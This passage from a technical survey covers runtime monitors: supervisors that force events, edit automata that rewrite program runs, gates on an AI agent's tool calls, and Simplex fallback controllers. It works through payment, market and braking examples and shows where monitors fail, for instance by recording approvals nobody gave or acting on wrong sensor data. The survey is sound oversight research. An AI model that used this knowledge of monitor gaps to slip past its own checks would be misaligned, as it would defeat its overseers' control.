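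Reniers and Cai developed the general theory for supervisors that can both disable and force events. An event may be forcible even if nobody can disable it. In their example, controllers can order an aircraft to land within fifteen minutes but cannot prevent it from landing eventually.

As the previous section explained, a conventional supervisor can enforce a desired set of sequences only if no uncontrollable event leads out of it. Reniers and Cai relax this condition. They call a desired set "forcibly-controllable" if, after every beginning s of a desired sequence, at least one of the following holds:

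- every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce after s stays within the desired behaviour;
- some forcible event after s stays within the desired behaviour, and the desired behaviour includes no event after s that is not forcible.

The second half of the second condition follows from how forcing works. Forcing an event cancels every other event possible at that point, so the designers cannot also require those events to remain possible.

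Reniers and Cai prove that a supervisor can produce exactly the desired behaviour, and always leave the plant able to complete its task, if and only if that behaviour is forcibly-controllable. If it isn't, an algorithm can find the largest part of it that is. In the worst case, the computing time grows with the square of the number of states multiplied by the number of events, the same as without forcing.

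The algorithm works backwards from bad states. If an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a bad one, the algorithm checks for a forcible event that leads to an acceptable state. If there is one, it keeps the original state but requires forcing there. Otherwise, it marks the original state as bad too. It also records which states it kept because of forcing, since the state a forced event leads to may later be marked bad, and then the state that relied on that event becomes bad as well.

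A small manufacturing line shows what designers gain when a supervisor can force actions. One machine makes pieces and a second machine processes them, and the first must not finish another piece before the second has started on the last one. A conventional supervisor cannot stop the first machine from finishing a piece once it has started, so it keeps that machine idle while a piece is waiting. A supervisor that can force the second machine to start can let the first one run, because it can make the second machine take the waiting piece before the next one is finished. It can therefore intervene later than the conventional supervisor and allow more actions in the meantime. Reniers and Cai found the same pattern in a model of a small factory whose machines can break down.

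These results assume that forcing is fast enough. In the factory model, a repair is a single event that the supervisor can force before the other machine's next event. A real repair takes time, and the other machine keeps running during it. Likewise, load shedding prevents a line from tripping only if operators or automatic switches disconnect customers before the line's protection reacts. The proof does not cover this timing, so the engineers have to check it separately.

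Forcing also weakens the containment argument. The supervised behaviour remains a subset of the plant's behaviour, but only because the plant model must include every action the supervisor might order. For the grid, these actions include disconnecting customers when no line is in danger.

Rules that require forcing do not always combine, unlike the rules of several halting monitors. Reniers and Cai give an example in which two specifications each work alone but not together. In a road version of their example, an obstacle lies ahead, and one specification permits only a left swerve while the other permits only a right swerve. Either swerve would pre-empt the collision, but a run that satisfies both specifications contains neither, so nothing is left to force and the collision happens.

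Finally, the supervisor may have to choose among several events it could force. Reniers and Cai call their supervisor "maximally permissive" partly because it leaves open every forcible event that would keep the system safe. They note that an implementation can force only one event at a time, and that under this restriction there is generally no single most permissive supervisor. If load shedding in either of two districts would save the line, the theory allows both, and someone else has to decide which district loses power.

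### Forcing when the supervisor cannot see everything

*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* studies supervisors that cannot observe some events. Several histories then look the same, and the supervisor has to make the same decision after each of them. To isolate the effect of forcing, the paper considers supervisors that can force events but not disable them.

One of its examples, given here with everyday names for the events, is a plant that opens either valve A or valve B. The supervisor has no sensor on the valves. The plant can then flush or fill if it opened valve A, and flush or overflow if it opened valve B. The rule forbids only the overflow. The supervisor can force the plant to flush, or force it to open a particular valve at the start.

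If the supervisor forces a flush after a valve has opened, the plant never overflows, but it never fills either. The supervisor cannot observe which valve is open, so it also prevents harmless filling. If the supervisor instead forces valve A at the start, the plant can fill or flush, but it never uses valve B, even though flushing after valve B would be safe. Each supervisor allows something useful that the other rules out, and no supervisor allows both.

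A supervisor that could disable the overflow would avoid this difficulty, because it could keep the overflow disabled at all times without knowing which valve was open, and filling would remain possible. Disabling removes only the event that the designers name. Forcing is harder to specify because it removes every alternative to the forced event, and those alternatives depend on a history that the supervisor may not know.

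The paper proves that a forcing supervisor can produce exactly the desired behaviour if and only if a condition called forcing consistency holds. The condition requires that, for each sequence of observations, one set of forcible events suits every history that could have produced it. A set suits a history in two cases. In the first, some of its events can happen next, and these are exactly the acceptable continuations. In the second, none of its events can happen next, and everything the plant might do is acceptable.

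With full observation, two achievable behaviours always combine into a larger achievable one, so a largest one exists. This does not always hold under partial observation, and designers may face several best supervisors, none of which allows everything that another does. Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation, because the paper's method tries every subset of the forcible events for each group of states that look alike. With 20 forcible events, that is about a million subsets per group. The paper leaves more efficient algorithms to future work.

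### Comparing the expected harm

Whether a replacement is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right and how much harm the replacement does when the alarm is wrong. In an invented example, a vehicle's monitor raises 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are real. Each real danger causes 100 units of harm if the monitor substitutes nothing, and braking prevents all of it. At each of the 990 false alarms, blocking does no harm, while unnecessary braking does either 0.05 units, for a slight delay, or 2 units, for a stop in heavy traffic.

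| | Unnecessary braking costs 0.05 | Unnecessary braking costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block and substitute nothing | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Substitute braking | 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 | 990 × 2 = 1,980 |

When unnecessary braking does the lower amount of harm, braking reduces total harm by about 95 per cent. When it does the higher amount, braking nearly doubles total harm, even though the alarm, the rule and the brakes are the same. Braking and not braking result in equal harm when each unnecessary braking does 1,000/990, or about 1.01, units of harm. With a more accurate alarm, braking can be worthwhile even if each unnecessary braking does 2 units of harm, provided at least 20 of the 1,000 alarms are real.

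Ray derives a similar rule for blocking or allowing an AI agent's tool call. Let p be the probability that the call breaks the rule, λ the weight of a violation and w the cost of blocking an acceptable call. The monitor should block if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is the difference that blocking makes to the expected costs later in the run. The same reasoning applies to the choice between braking and substituting nothing. With p = 0.01, λ = 100 and w = 0.05, the left side is about 0.95. Even the cheap braking is therefore a mistake if each intervention adds more than 0.95 units of later cost, for example because annoyed drivers switch the monitor off.

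Designers cannot estimate Γ from records of the system's behavior without the monitor. Ray constructs two systems whose records and alarms are identical without intervention, but after a block, one ends its run safely and the other proposes a new violation.

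## What does a rule leave open once the monitor may write actions of its own?

A rule divides runs into good and bad ones. A monitor that writes its own actions must also choose a good run to replace each bad one, and the usual definition of correct enforcement leaves that choice open. Researchers have studied the problem mainly with edit automata, a model of monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others.

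### How an edit automaton works

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, define these automata formally. In the simpler version that Ligatti and colleagues published in 2005, the automaton has a set of states, an initial state and a transition function δ. For the current state q and the program's next action a, the function gives one of two results:

δ(q, a) = (q′, b) or δ(q, a) = (q′, ·).

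In the first case, the automaton emits the action b, moves to state q′ and considers a again from there. In the second case, it removes a and emits nothing. All other responses are combinations of these two steps.

| Response | Steps |
|---|---|
| Accept a | Emit a, then remove a |
| Suppress a | Remove a |
| Insert b before a | Emit b, then accept a |
| Replace a with b | Emit b, then remove a |
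| Halt the program | Remove a and every later action |

The automaton can also hold an action back. It removes the action, records it in its state and emits it later, or never.

### What soundness and transparency fix

Let E(σ) be the output of the monitor when the program proposes the run σ. Ligatti and colleagues say that the monitor effectively enforces the rule P if two conditions hold for every σ:

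- soundness: P(E(σ));
- transparency: P(σ) ⇒ E(σ) ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ means "has the same effect as". The designers define it for each system, so it is part of the specification. They might decide that closing a file twice is equivalent to closing it once, or that the order in which a program opens two files makes no difference. If two runs are equivalent, the rule must allow both or forbid both.

If σ is good, soundness and transparency together determine the output, up to equivalence. If σ is bad, transparency requires nothing, and soundness requires only that the output be good. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury point out in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* that the monitor may then emit any good run, even one unrelated to what the program was doing. Their example is the rule that every opened file must eventually be closed. A program opens and closes several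 files correctly but leaves the last one open. The monitor could close that file, or suppress its opening and everything the program did with it. But it could also delete all the correct open-close pairs, or add events the program never proposed.

For a safety property, the monitor has less freedom before the first violation and complete freedom afterwards. Suppose that ≅ means plain equality and that the program may stop at any point. Until the first violation the run is good, so the monitor must have emitted exactly what the program proposed. After the violation, no continuation can make the run good again. The output is therefore

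E(σ) = the part of σ before the violation, followed by anything the rule permits.

If the payment assistant makes ten proper transfers and then proposes a 5,000-dollar transfer, the first ten go through unchanged. After that, a sound and transparent monitor may make a partial payment of 1,000 dollars, empty the account in 1,000-dollar transfers, or refuse every later invoice. Transparency does not cover later invoices, even proper ones, because they belong to a run that contains a violation.

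A loose definition of ≅ gives the monitor still more freedom. In another example from Ligatti and colleagues, passengers who board a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, either before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor can't determine whether they will show one later, so it immediately inserts the action "show ticket to driver". This is transparent, because the designers count showing a ticket twice as equivalent to showing it once. It is also sound, because every trace in which someone boards now includes showing a ticket. But the trace is also correct for a passenger who never had a ticket, because the monitor inserted the required action.

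### The apple market

The best-known illustration of the gap is a small market in which customers must pay for the apples they take. The actions include take(n) and pay(n), for n apples, and browse. A customer may pay before or after taking the apples, and the two orders are equivalent. A customer who has paid may browse before taking the apples. If a customer takes apples and does anything other than pay for them next, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

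Ligatti and colleagues drew an edit automaton for this policy by hand. They also proved that, for finite runs, every rule a monitor can check has an edit automaton that effectively enforces it. The automaton in their proof holds back every action until the run so far is good, then emits everything it has held back. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, tried, as an exercise, to show that the hand-drawn automaton was an instance of the theorem. They could not, because the two automata behave differently on bad runs.

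Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, then pays for two apples and takes two. The input is take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2).

The hand-drawn automaton holds back take(1). The next action is browsing rather than payment, so the automaton emits a warning and suppresses both actions. It then holds back pay(2) until take(2) completes the purchase. The output is warn; take(2); pay(2).

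The automaton from the proof also holds back take(1). Once the customer has browsed instead of paying, no later action can make the run good, so the automaton never releases anything and the customer loses a fully paid purchase of two apples. It also could not have issued a warning, because it can only emit actions that the program proposed.

Bielova and Massacci read the English policy as requiring a third output, `warn; browse; pay(2); take(2)`. On their reading, the monitor should replace taking the unpaid apple with a warning, keep the browsing because it is harmless, and keep the second purchase because it is valid.

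| Input | Hand-drawn automaton | Automaton from the proof | Bielova and Massacci's reading of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay(1); take(1) | take(1); pay(1) | pay(1); take(1) | pay(1); take(1) |
| take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; take(2); pay(2) | nothing | warn; browse; pay(2); take(2) |
| take(1); pay(2); take(2) | warn | nothing | pay(2); take(2) |

On the good run in the first row, the outputs differ only in an order that the policy ignores. On the two bad runs, all three columns differ.

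Both automata meet the definition of effective enforcement, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Its only input is P, which classifies runs as good or bad but doesn't specify which good run should replace a given bad one. One suitable automaton is enough to prove the theorem, and the proof uses one that is easy to describe. A different proof could use another, but any reason for preferring that automaton would have to come from something other than P.

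The policy as stated in English also leaves some cases unclear. If a customer does pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2), the customer might still be owed an apple for the first payment, or the second payment might have cancelled the first. Bielova and Massacci list this run among the unclear cases and put a question mark beside their answer. They also note that the original example never states P as an exact condition on runs. Without such a condition, strictly speaking, nobody could check the claim that the hand-drawn automaton enforces P.

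Bielova and Massacci show that the automaton from the proof always outputs the longest good beginning of the input, and that its output at any moment is a prefix of what the program has proposed. It therefore keeps the containment guarantee of a halting monitor, as long as the delay does not change what the program does next. However, they write that "the only available theoretical fix is amputation", meaning that one bad step can make the automaton discard the rest of the run.

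The same behaviour appears in their practical version of the construction. Designers draw the policy as a finite automaton with some states marked as accepting. The monitor follows the program through this automaton and keeps a queue of actions. When a step leads to an accepting state, the monitor emits the queue and the new action. When a step leads to any other state, the monitor adds the action to the queue. If the policy has no transition for a step, the monitor moves to a state it can never leave and discards everything from then on.

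### Constraining the repair

Limiting the kinds of edit a monitor may make can narrow the choice. Bielova and Massacci define a class of "late" automata, which may delay actions but always emit a prefix of the input. Automata in a narrower class must also release either everything they have held back or nothing at each step. Both restrictions prevent a monitor from inventing actions, such as the forged cable-car ticket, but they also prevent it from issuing the warning in the market or skipping the unpaid apple while keeping the later purchase.

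A second approach ranks the possible repairs. Taleb and colleagues describe work by Khoury and others that ranks runs by an order of preference separate from the rule, and work by Drábik and others that assigns a cost to each of the monitor's actions and looks for the lowest-cost repair. Taleb and colleagues build on both. The first part of their monitor generates every modification of the run that the designers allow, the second discards those that break the rule, and the third ranks the rest and selects the best.

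They give the example of a program that reads a secret file and then sends a message, under a rule that forbids sending after such a read unless the program has first logged the message. The monitor can satisfy the rule by halting the program before it sends, suppressing the read, suppressing the send, or inserting a log entry. A ranking that favours keeping the program's own actions would select the log entry, and the message would go out. That is a good result if the designers wanted the log only as a record, but if they took an entry as a sign that somebody had approved the message, the monitor has recorded an approval that nobody gave.

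Choosing the repair with the fewest edits does not determine which repair to use, even in the market example. In the table, each insertion, deletion or replacement of an action in the input take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) counts as one edit.

| Output | Edits | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | Loses the paid purchase as well |
| warn; take(2); pay(2) | 3 | Receives a warning and keeps the purchase |
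| warn; browse; pay(2); take(2) | 1 | Receives a warning and keeps the purchase |
| browse; pay(2); take(2) | 1 | Keeps the purchase and hears nothing about the apple |
| take(1); pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) | 1 | Keeps the first apple and pays for it without having agreed to |

Counting edits rules out the first two outputs but leaves a warning, silence and a forced sale tied, so designers still have to specify which one they want.

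Bielova and Massacci (2011), in *Predictability of Enforcement*, turn to a further criterion, predictability. The idea resembles continuity in calculus: a small departure from good behaviour should not cause a large change in the output. In a simple version, designers choose a distance d between runs and two limits, δ and ε, and require that for every bad run σ and every good run ρ,

d(σ, ρ) ≤ δ ⇒ d(E(σ), ρ) ≤ ε.

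Suppose the customer who took the unpaid apple and browsed then makes 100 proper purchases. Deleting the first action would leave a good run of 201 actions, so the customer's run is one edit away from a good one. The automaton from the proof emits nothing, which is 201 edits away from that good run, and the distance grows with every further purchase. The hand-drawn automaton emits a warning followed by all 100 purchases, which is one edit away if we ignore the order of taking and paying. This test therefore distinguishes two monitors that soundness and transparency do not.

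Predictability adds a distance measure and two limits to the specification, and the guarantee is worthless if the measure is poorly chosen. For example, if distance is the number of edits, a transfer to the wrong account counts as close to a transfer to the right one because they differ by a single edit.

Suppose a hospital rule forbids dispensing a drug to a patient before an allergy check, and a nurse skips the check for one of forty patients. A monitor that outputs only the longest sequence of initial actions that obeys the rule withholds the drug from this patient and everyone after. If the designers also specify where one patient's treatment ends and the next begins, the monitor can suppress only the faulty dispensing and let the others proceed, but the patient who is denied the drug may need it urgently. Inserting the missing check also takes only one edit, but it is a good repair only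 if the monitor can consult the patient's allergy record. If the monitor merely writes "check done", the trace obeys the rule, but the patient may still receive a dangerous drug.

### What holding actions back makes possible

Editing also lets monitors enforce rules that they can't enforce by halting. For example, the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation isn't a safety property, but an edit automaton enforces it by holding back the payment, and everything after it, until the confirmation arrives.

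| The program proposes | The monitor emits |
|---|---|
| browse | browse |
| pay | nothing yet |
| browse | nothing yet |
| confirm | pay; browse; confirm |

If the confirmation never comes, the payment never goes out. The output obeys the rule at every moment, and a good run eventually comes out complete and in its original order.

For programs that may run forever, Ligatti and colleagues identify the rules that this method can enforce and call them renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run is good exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are good. During a good infinite run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held back. The monitor must also be able to check whether any given finite run is good, and the empty run must be good. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any rule that requires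 a run to consist of complete transactions.

The rule that every opened file must eventually be closed is not a renewal property. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, so the run satisfies the rule. But at least one file is open at every moment after the start, so no beginning of the run except the empty one satisfies the rule, and the monitor would hold back the whole run forever. Under strict equality, edit automata can enforce rules beyond the renewal properties only in a corner case, where the monitor can compute the rest of the run in advance.

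In practice, holding actions back also requires that the program continue as though its actions had taken effect, and that a delayed action do the same thing it would have done immediately. For example, an order to buy shares at the market price may cost more after an hour in the queue.

A monitor can also enforce more rules if the designers know which runs the program can produce. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must close all its resources before it exits. If an earlier tool has inserted the closing commands at every exit, a halting monitor can safely let the program open a resource, because the program will close it before exiting. The specification then includes the assumption that every exit has these commands, and if the tool missed one, the monitor can let through a run that breaks the rule.

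### Gates that decide before an irreversible action

Many monitors cannot delay actions. Ray analyses gates that decide once, before each proposed tool call takes effect, whether to allow it, block it or substitute another action. The decision depends on the proposed call, the actions that have already taken effect and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes that these answers are correct. Ray's version of transparency is also stricter than the earlier one. At every step of a good run, the actions that have taken effect must be exactly those proposed so far, which rules out both delay and loose equivalence.

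No such gate can enforce the rule about payments and confirmations. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the gate cannot take the payment back. If the program was about to confirm, blocking the payment or substituting a different action interferes with a run that would have followed the rule. Substituting an equivalent payment does not help, because that payment may also go unconfirmed.

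Ray's theorem generalises this case. If at least one run satisfies a rule, a gate can enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if

- the rule is a safety property, and
- the gate can determine, from the answers available to it, whether a finite run can still be continued into a good one.

One direction is simple, because the gate can block each action that would make a good continuation impossible. For the other direction, suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then there is a bad infinite run x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose every finite beginning can still be continued into a good run. The proof goes through this run step by step:

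1. When the program proposes x₁, some good run also begins with x₁. Transparency forces the gate to allow it.
2. Suppose the gate has allowed every action before xₜ. Some good run begins with the same actions up to and including xₜ. The gate has the same information in both runs, so it must allow xₜ as well.
3. The gate therefore allows every action of the bad run, which contradicts soundness.

Letting the gate substitute actions does not change the set of rules it can enforce. Transparency still forbids it to alter the proposal at any of these steps, and a substitution alters the proposal just as a block does, so no new rules become enforceable. The gate can still enforce every rule it could before, because it can always choose to block instead.

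Ligatti and colleagues had proved something similar in 2003. If the program may produce any run at all, and the monitor must pass on each action of a good run before it considers the next, then edit automata can enforce only safety properties, exactly like monitors that halt, even though they can write new actions. An edit automaton can enforce more on such programs only if it may delay actions or change good runs into equivalent ones.

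The theorem assumes that blocking has no external effect, so it does not show that blocking is enough for a moving machine such as the cart.

Substitution can still make a gate more useful, provided that it does not itself break the rule. Ray calls a rewrite prefix-safe if the following holds for the sequence u of actions that have taken effect and the replacement a′:

if u can still be continued into a good run, then u followed by a′ can be too.

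Whether a replacement passes this test can depend on earlier actions. Suppose a rule limits the total paid to each supplier to 1,000 dollars a day. A supplier has already received 700 dollars today, and the assistant proposes paying another 500. Reducing the payment to 300 is prefix-safe because it brings the total to exactly 1,000. A fixed instruction to replace every excessive payment with one of 1,000 dollars would fail the test here, because the total would reach 1,700.

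Ray also calculates how much such rewrites can reduce the expected loss. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects an acceptable action, and let blocking one have a loss of 1. If every such action has a prefix-safe replacement with a loss of at most ℓ, where ℓ is between 0 and 1, the expected loss falls from α to at most ℓα. With α = 0.10 and ℓ = 0.3, it falls from 0.10 to at most 0.03. The designers have to supply ℓ, which can't be derived from the rule. Under the daily limit, a 300-dollar payment is prefix-safe whether it goes to the supplier or to a stranger who has received nothing that day, but only the payment to the supplier does any of what the assistant was asked to do.

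The calculation also covers only false alarms, so it leaves out cases like the forged invoice, where a reduced payment is worse than none. Ray treats referral to a human reviewer as a special case of substitution only when the reviewer always returns a prefix-safe action, and makes no claim about reviewers who can be wrong.

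## What must be right before a Simplex fallback controller can take over safely?

In a Simplex system, designers choose the replacement before the system runs, and it is a whole controller rather than a single action. When the monitor rejects a command from the nominal controller, it switches to this fallback controller, which issues every command until the monitor returns control. The monitor therefore doesn't have to compute a good action at runtime, but the fallback has to work in every situation where it might take over.

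Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) recall in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that engineers first used Simplex to upgrade control software safely while it was running. More recent work applies it to controllers that contain machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback need not offer the same functions as the controller it replaces. A delivery drone's fallback, for instance, might only be able to land.

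### How the monitor decides when to switch

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call a state recoverable if the fallback controller in use can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Let R be the set of these states. R can be smaller than the recoverable set defined earlier, which also includes states from which only a better controller could keep the system safe.

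The monitor checks the system every Δt seconds:

1. It measures the state and reads the nominal controller's command.
2. It uses a model to calculate every state the system could pass through during the next Δt seconds under that command, and every state it could be in at the end.
3. If none of these states is unsafe and all the end states are in R, the nominal controller keeps control.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over at once.
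5. The fallback keeps control until a separate hand-back condition holds.

Yang and colleagues specify the first four steps but not the hand-back. The monitor has to look ahead because it cannot intervene between checks. If it waited until the system had left R, the fallback could no longer guarantee safety.

### The safety argument

The proof shows by induction that the system is in R at every check while the nominal controller is in charge.

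- At the start, the system is in R by assumption.
- Suppose it is in R at some check. If the test in step 3 succeeds, the system stays safe until the next check and is in R again at that moment. If the test fails, the fallback takes over from a state in R and keeps the system safe from then on, by the definition of R.

If the monitor later hands control back, the argument starts again from the state at that moment, so that state must pass the test too. The proof works however bad the nominal controller is, but it uses all of these assumptions:

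- The rule counts every dangerous state as unsafe.
- The system starts in R.
- The fallback really does keep the system safe from every state in R.
- The model covers everything the system can do, including disturbances.
- The measured state is correct, or its error stays within a limit that the calculation allows for.
- The monitor runs every Δt seconds, and the command stays constant between checks.
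- The calculation finishes in time, and the fallback's first command takes effect without delay.
- The computer, the actuators and the connections between them work.

Yang and colleagues state the last of these openly: engineers do not intend Simplex to tolerate hardware failures.

Slagel and colleagues proved a general version of the argument in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Let S be the safety property, M the condition under which the nominal controller may continue, and G a condition that guarantees the fallback can cope. To apply the theorem to a particular system, engineers have to prove three things:

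1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. If the nominal controller runs from a safe state under monitoring, S continues to hold, and M or G holds when it stops.
3. If the fallback starts where G holds, S continues to hold for as long as it runs.

The nominal controller can remain a black box, apart from limits on what it can do, such as a maximum acceleration. A machine-checked proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't show that the real brakes achieve the deceleration in the model.

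### Braking on a wet road

A car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle. The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback brakes as hard as it can, which the designers assume means 8 m/s². The nominal controller holds the speed constant. At speed v, with braking b, the monitor must not let the nominal controller continue unless the distance to the obstacle is at least

v²/(2b) + vΔt = 400/16 + 20 · 0.1 = 25 + 2 = 27 metres.

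The car travels 2 metres in the tenth of a second before the next check and then needs 25 metres to stop, for a total of 27 metres. If the nominal controller could also accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the total would rise to about 27.8 metres.

If the road is wet and allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance doubles.

| Braking the road allows | Distance needed | Result if the fallback takes over at 27 m |
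|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 + 2 = 27 m | The car stops 2 metres short |
| 4 m/s² | 50 + 2 = 52 m | The car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s |

The impact speed is √(400 − 2 · 4 · 27), or 13.6 m/s. On the wet road, the fallback is right to brake but starts 25 metres too late. Braking still helps, because the car hits with less than half the energy it would have had if a monitor had only blocked acceleration and let it coast.

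A fallback can also take over in time and still cause harm if its specification omits a hazard. Suppose the road is dry and a fallen branch lies just beyond a level crossing. The fallback stops the car 2 metres short of the branch, on the railway tracks. The braking rate, the sensors and the takeover distance are all correct, and the car obeys the rule about obstacles. Moving the takeover point changes where the car stops, but the specification still doesn't require the fallback to keep off the tracks.

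A late takeover and an unsuitable fallback need different remedies. Designers can prevent a late takeover with a larger margin, though this causes more interventions. If the fallback is wrong for the situation, a larger margin only makes it act more often. An unsuitable fallback also adds a new danger, whereas a late takeover mostly fails to remove an existing one.

### The fallback policy

If the fallback policy is wrong, the monitor can turn a harmless situation into an accident. A blocking monitor avoids this risk because it has no fallback policy, but a moving machine still needs a default command when the monitor blocks the original one.

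Maderbacher and colleagues criticise many papers for assuming that the fallback and the switching logic are already verified. They illustrate the problem with a system whose only variable, x, must stay between −3 and 8. At each step, x either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The fallback outputs "down" if x is between 0 and 5, "up" if x is between −5 and 0, and "continue" otherwise. If x starts between 0 and 1, the fallback keeps it between −1 and 2 forever. But if the fallback takes over when x is 6 and rising, it outputs "continue", and x passes the limit of 8.

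Their method first computes the states from which the fallback is provably safe. Whenever the nominal controller is about to leave this region, the method checks whether the fallback is also safe from the new state and, if so, adds that state to the region. In the example, this extends the region from 2 up to 4. At 6 the check fails, so the method searches for a repair, meaning a short series of commands that leads back into the region. It finds "down, down" and adds it to the fallback. A second repair extends the region to the limit of 8. The repaired fallback is correct for the model and the rule, but the method would not detect the railway tracks if the designers left them out of both.

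A fallback can also be proved safe and still behave in a way nobody would want. In the braking example of Slagel and colleagues, the equation for the fallback keeps the acceleration at −A even after the vehicle has stopped. Taken literally, this equation would make the vehicle then reverse. The safety property would still hold, because it only limits how close the vehicle comes to the wall in front.

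Slagel, White and colleagues apply the same framework to drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. In one example, a second drone approaches head-on, and the fallback moves the first drone sideways until the other has passed. They suggest package delivery between tall buildings as an application, but the safety property covers only the distance between the two drones, so a drone that hits a wall while avoiding the other still satisfies it.

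### The plant model

On the wet road, the error was in the plant model, which describes how the car responds to commands. A blocking monitor that uses the same model to decide when to forbid acceleration would also act too late. A rule that needs no model of motion, such as a speed limit, avoids this error but may not prevent the collision.

If designers assumed the worst road conditions, the fallback would always take over at 52 metres and might rarely give up control in ordinary traffic.

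Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, address faults that change the physical system while it is running. They note that the original Simplex design deals with software failures, and that its safe region may no longer be valid after physical damage. They describe the system by

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where x is the state, u is the command, and A and B are known. The term f stands for everything the known part leaves out. It is small in a healthy system and grows after a fault. One of their examples is a cart that balances a pendulum, in which damage to the wheels increases friction.

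RSimplex adds an "uncertainty monitor" that computes a smoothed estimate of f by comparing the actual motion with the motion that A and B predict. The fallback takes over if this estimate exceeds what a healthy system could produce, or if the state is about to leave the safe region. It then subtracts the estimate from its commands to cancel the effect of the fault.

The fallback controller can't cancel the fault completely, so Wang and colleagues prove that the real system's state stays within a distance ε of the state of an ideal, fault-free system. They then shrink the safe region by ε on all sides. If the ideal system stays in the smaller region, the real one stays in the original region, where all the safety limits hold.

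Researchers simulated an aircraft's pitching motion and injected a fault that made the disturbance roughly three times as large. Across 5,000 runs with different starting states and fault times, the uncertainty monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of runs.

The proof requires designers to know in advance how large f can become and how quickly faults can follow one another. It also excludes sensor and actuator failures, so it does not cover the wet road. There, the missing braking force depends on the command, so there is little to detect until somebody brakes hard. The fallback would respond by commanding more braking, which the tyres cannot deliver. RSimplex replaces the assumption that the model is right with the weaker assumption that its error has a certain form and a known limit.

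### The switching boundary

Even with a good fallback and a correct model, designers must calculate R, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. If the calculated set is too large, the fallback takes over too late, and if it is too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily. A blocking monitor with a misplaced boundary also intervenes too late or unnecessarily, but its unnecessary interventions only withhold actions.

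Yang and colleagues calculate the boundary with a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B never increases while the fallback is in control.

If B is at most 0 when the fallback takes over, it can never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and take

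B = v² − 2bd.

At 20 m/s, with b = 8, B reaches 0 at exactly 25 metres. While the car brakes at 8 m/s², v falls by 8 each second and d falls by v each second, so B changes at a rate of

2v · (−8) − 2 · 8 · (−v) = −16v + 16v = 0.

B therefore stays constant, and the certificate is valid. If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², B changes at a rate of −8v + 16v = 8v, so it grows as the car moves. The car can then cross the boundary even if it was on the safe side when the fallback controller took over.

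A computer has to search for B when the system is more complicated. Yang and colleagues used an optimisation program to find it and a separate program to verify the result, because the optimiser can return incorrect solutions. For a car that must halt at a stop sign, the search took about 1.5 seconds and the verification 0.3 seconds. The real sign was at position 11.3, but they found a certificate only after placing the sign 1.3 units closer in the calculation. A boundary found this way can therefore be stricter than the physics requires.

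*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) examines Simplex systems with several candidate controllers. It likewise concludes that safe switching depends on how well designers can describe the fallback's recoverable region.

The boundary also depends on timing. In the first braking example from Slagel and colleagues, a vehicle starts from rest and must not travel more than L metres. Its maximum acceleration and braking rate are both A. The researchers found during the proof that the time between checks must not exceed √(L/A). With L = 100 metres and A = 4 m/s², this limit is 5 seconds. In that time, a vehicle at full acceleration covers 50 metres and reaches 20 m/s, so it needs all of the remaining 50 metres to stop. The researchers found a similar limit when they tried to prove that a drone keeps its distance from the one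 ahead.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a programming framework for robots, allows for two periods instead of one, because the next check may be a whole period away and the fallback may need up to another period to issue its first command. For the car at constant speed, this raises the takeover distance from 27 to 29 metres. The calculation also assumes the worst command the nominal controller could give.

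Desai and colleagues tested SOTER with a simulated drone that flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. A fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had decided to switch, but the operating system did not run the fallback in time. They believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they left this to future work.

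The crashes show that a correct decision to switch can still fail if the fallback starts late. If the monitor decides to switch 27 metres from the obstacle but the fallback starts half a second late, only 17 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s on a dry road. A blocking monitor can avoid this particular delay if it holds back each command until approval, because no other program has to start.

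### Trust in the sensors

If the sensor reports 27 metres when the obstacle is 22 metres away, the fallback takes over 5 metres late and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A blocking monitor that relied on the same sensor would also miss the danger. If the sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, only the Simplex monitor makes the car brake.

A fallback also needs its sensors for as long as it is in control, whereas a blocking monitor uses them for one decision at a time. A drone that tries to land with a wrong altitude reading can crash even if the monitor switched at the right moment. If the monitor and the fallback share a sensor, a single fault can give both a wrong reading.

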